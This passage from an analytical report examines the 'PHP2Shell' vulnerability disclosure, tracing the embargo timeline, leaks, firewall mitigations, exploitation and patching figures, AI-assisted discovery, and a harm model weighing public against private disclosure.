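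According to Wiz's timeline, which Willison (2026) reproduces, PHP acknowledged the company's report only on 21 September and then began work on a coordinated fix. That is hard to reconcile with this work having been a top priority since 11 August, unless the team was already working on Calif's report and was slow to answer Wiz.

The last day of the embargo is unusually well documented. Fastly's *PHP2Shell* combines the Foundation's account with records from the company's firewalls, and Amazon and Cloudflare have published what they saw. The times are in UTC, and some are approximate.

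| When | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11 August | Calif reports a working attack, and OpenAI independently points to the same cause |
| 24 August | Wiz reports its findings |
| 17 October | Somebody tries an exploit on one of Amazon's decoy servers |
| 20 October, 15:00 | The flaws' reference numbers appear online, without technical details |
| 20 October, 19:30 | PHP announces that a fix is coming and moves it forward by a day |
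| 20 October, 20:00 | Calif mistakenly publishes a video of its attack working |
| 21 October, 02:00 | Amazon sees the first of several exploits that day |
| 21 October, 03:02 | Cloudflare switches on firewall rules against the attack |
| 21 October, 03:59 | Fastly sees the first scanning tool named after the flaws |
| 21 October, 07:41 | The security company Chainguard publishes software containing the fix |
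| 21 October, 14:00 | PHP releases the patch |

The reference numbers alone seem to have helped attackers little. Fastly saw no tools named after the flaws until about 13 hours after the numbers leaked. The first tool appeared roughly eight hours after the video, which the Foundation blames for speeding up work on exploits. The video revealed few technical details, but it confirmed that the attack worked. Fastly declines to guess what prompted any particular tool, and the cause is hard to isolate because so many announcements came out that evening.

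Chainguard's early release broke the embargo more clearly, since attackers could compare its software with the old version. Tom's Hardware calls this an accident, but *The Hackening* (thezvi, 2026) quotes Dan Lorenc of Chainguard describing it as his own decision and apologising for the stress it caused. The release probably did less damage than it would have a day earlier, because at least one exploit kit was already circulating.

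### Protection before disclosure

Linux distributions received the patches before the public did, according to Help Net Security's *PHP2Shell* (2026), and Cloudflare's firewall rules covered all its customers, including those who pay nothing. The rules went live at 03:02, 11 hours before the patch, according to Krebs on Security, while The Vanguard USA's *PHP2Shell* puts the gap at about nine hours. Either way, Cloudflare protected many websites without their owners having to do anything, so τ was close to zero for those sites.

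The protection was partial. An ordinary firewall rule detects a telltale piece of text in a request, but this attack has none, because it works by making a request fail at a precise moment. Japan's computer emergency centre warned that measures of this kind cover only particular routes of attack. Preparing them also risked a leak. The Foundation had sent advice to a few providers of critical infrastructure, and that advice may have leaked at about 23:00 on 20 October.

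### Millions of attempts

Matthew Prince, Cloudflare's chief executive, said his company saw thousands of attempts to use the flaws in the ten hours before the announcement. *AI Found Catastrophic Vulnerabilities in PHP, Running on 70% of All Websites* (Richter, 2026) quotes a post in which he reported tens of thousands in the 45 minutes after the announcement, hundreds of thousands within two hours, and then millions.

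The counts include many people who were not attacking anyone, so they are weaker evidence than they appear to be of the flood of low-capability attackers that critics of publication expect. By midday on 22 October, Fastly had stored about 250,000 requests from tools named after the flaws. About a third of that traffic carried a label describing it as defensive, for instance as an authorised check for unpatched machines. An attacker could fake such a label, but many organisations really were checking their own servers.

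Many of the real attackers had tools that didn't work. ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders* quotes Christiaan Beek of the security company Rapid7 as saying that a large share of the circulating exploits were "clearly AI-generated" by people who lacked the expertise to finish them. For an attack to work, the attacker needs to know how the target's particular build of PHP arranges its memory, which is hard to find out remotely without crashing the program. In the model, l depends on how many attackers succeed, and here the number of attempts was a very poor guide to its value.

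### Servers that stayed exposed

Servers running a recent version of PHP were easy to patch, but nearly 73% of installations ran versions the project no longer supported, and about 8% were still on version 5. After the alarm, PHP published source-code fixes for three unsupported versions (7.4, 8.0 and 8.1), and volunteers and companies made packages for even older ones. Phone systems, firewalls and other equipment also contain PHP, often without their owners' knowledge.

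Censys, a company that scans the internet, at first counted about 45.7 million vulnerable installations. By the time Tom's Hardware published its article, the number had fallen to around 29 million. Cybernews' *PHP won’t let admins catch a break* (2026), published on 19 November, puts the starting figure at over 50 million, with more than half still unpatched.

These numbers could be too high or too low. A server that gets the fix without a change in its version number still counts as unpatched. As a sensible precaution, many administrators also stopped their servers from reporting a version, which leaves 62% of PHP servers that Censys can't classify as safe or unsafe.

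If exactly half had been patched 29 days after the release, a steady pace would give an average wait of about 42 days. The true average is probably much longer, because people who can patch easily do so first, and some forgotten equipment will never get the fix. Cybernews' *PHP releases emergency patches for critical remote code execution flaws* reports that the next release of version 8.5, that same month, fixed 18 more flaws, including one that people compared to PHP2Shell. Administrators who had finished patching in October therefore had to patch again.

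### Conflicting accounts of the break-ins

The Foundation told WIRED in October that it had seen no successful attacks. Its director, Elizabeth Barron, also said she had no evidence of anyone exploiting the flaws before the fix. Xataka's *Casi todo internet se sostiene en PHP* (2026) reports this alongside Amazon's discovery of an attempted exploit on 17 October. The two accounts are compatible because Amazon's machine was a decoy rather than a real website, and Infosecurity Magazine's *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure* notes that nobody knows whether the early exploits would have worked on real systems.

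Later reports do describe break-ins. About three weeks after the patch, Daniel Card, a security consultant, told ITPro about a handful of break-ins, mainly through Palo Alto firewalls whose administration pages were open to the internet. Cybernews reports that another security company identified dozens of compromised firewalls, and that hackers with suspected links to China used the flaws to enter a network affiliated with the US government. Tom's Hardware describes an attack on 25 servers apparently linked to the US government, in which the attackers combined PHP2Shell with a second flaw to gain full control. This may be the same government incident that Cybernews reported.

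Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, concluded at the end of October that a wave of mass hacking had been "largely averted". That still seems right, and the most serious known break-in looks like the work of a capable attacker. The reason the mass attacks failed is less clear. The firewall rules and quick patching must have helped, but so did the difficulty of the attack, and a flaw that was easier to exploit might have led to much more damage.

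The alarm itself was disruptive. The UK government took 32 services offline, largely as a precaution, and the St. Louis Fed closed its public database of economic statistics. Australia's cyber-security agency took down the website that carried its own advice about the flaws. In December, Irei (2026) was still asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the profession had overreacted. Card complained that people had too little information to judge their own risk, which is a problem with an embargo that breaks before its details are ready to publish.

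### Could attackers have done what Calif and Wiz did?

A related type of attack had been discussed since 2004, but two companies found the same flaws within about three weeks of each other. This is strong evidence that AI had made the discovery much easier, but weaker evidence about attackers.

OpenAI's discovery is weak evidence of independent discovery. OpenAI found the same cause on the day of Calif's report, but Calif was working in an OpenAI programme with OpenAI's models, so their work had a lot in common even if neither copied the other. Wiz's discovery is better evidence, though Wiz used one of the same models, GPT-5.6 Sol, along with a Google model and its own tool. Both companies also employ specialists. According to Card, a person at Calif decided where the AI should look, building on a bug from 2004. Ryan Austin of Calif warned that no model finds every bug "with simple prompts".

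Chainguard's experience suggests the opposite. Lorenc says that one of the original researchers told his company on a Friday, apparently 16 October, that something was coming in PHP. That night his team ran an advanced model in its own software, gave it little more than a request to "find bad vulnerabilities in PHP", and found the same issue. The next day the team confirmed that some of its findings matched the original report.

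The team had a hint, so its discovery wasn't fully independent. But the hint, as Lorenc describes it, didn't identify which part of PHP to search, and a state agency would probably think of attacking PHP without one, because most of the web runs on it. If Lorenc's account is accurate, a capable attacker with a similar model could probably have found the flaws that summer just by looking. A low-capability attacker might have produced a list of suspected bugs, but probably not an exploit that worked on other people's servers.

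Treating the 18 days between Calif and Wiz (1 to 19 August) as a typical discovery time would be a mistake. If capable attackers took 18 days on average, each would have had a 99% chance of finding the flaws before the patch. But the only public evidence of an attack before the leak is a single attempt on a decoy, 77 days after Calif's apparent discovery. Amazon doesn't know how that person got the exploit. They may have discovered the flaws independently, or the exploit may have leaked from the growing group of people who knew about the embargo.

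Attackers may have been slower than Wiz, or they may have been quiet, like those behind most of the secret attacks in Symantec's records. The evidence may also have been deleted. Lowenstein Sandler advised clients to keep server logs from 1 August onwards, particularly if their servers normally delete them after 30 days. A server with that setting had deleted its August logs weeks before the public heard of the flaws.

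### The PHP dates in the model

PHP released the patch 71 days after Calif's report, so E was about 2.3 months. Based on the Censys figures, τ appears to have been at least 1.4 months. If we pessimistically assume that capable attackers needed only 18 days on average to rediscover the flaws, and keep the invented harm figures of 10 and 30, publishing on 11 August would have caused a total harm of about 148, compared with about 73 for telling the PHP team first. The private warning does less harm even with such fast rediscovery because it keeps low-capability attackers out for ten weeks.

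Since so few of their attempts succeeded, 30 is probably too high for l. With l = 5 the totals are 56 and 38, so the private warning still does less harm. If outdated servers raise τ to a year, the original figures with no cut-off give 572 and 497, and the private warning prevents only 13% of the harm. The embargo protected people while PHP's developers were building the fix, but did little for anyone who couldn't install it.

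With τ at 1.4 months and l at 30, publishing on 11 August would have been better only if the alarm had led to a patch within about 13 days. A patch that fast is conceivable, since the October alarm quickly brought in people to repair old versions. But they were adapting a finished fix, while in August the developers still had to choose one. A rushed change to the core of PHP could also have broken many of the websites it was meant to protect.

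Even if Calif had told nobody, PHP would still have received Wiz's report 13 days later, and perhaps OpenAI's even sooner. The model's formula for withholding assumes that only attackers might find the flaw again, but here defenders found it next and reported it.
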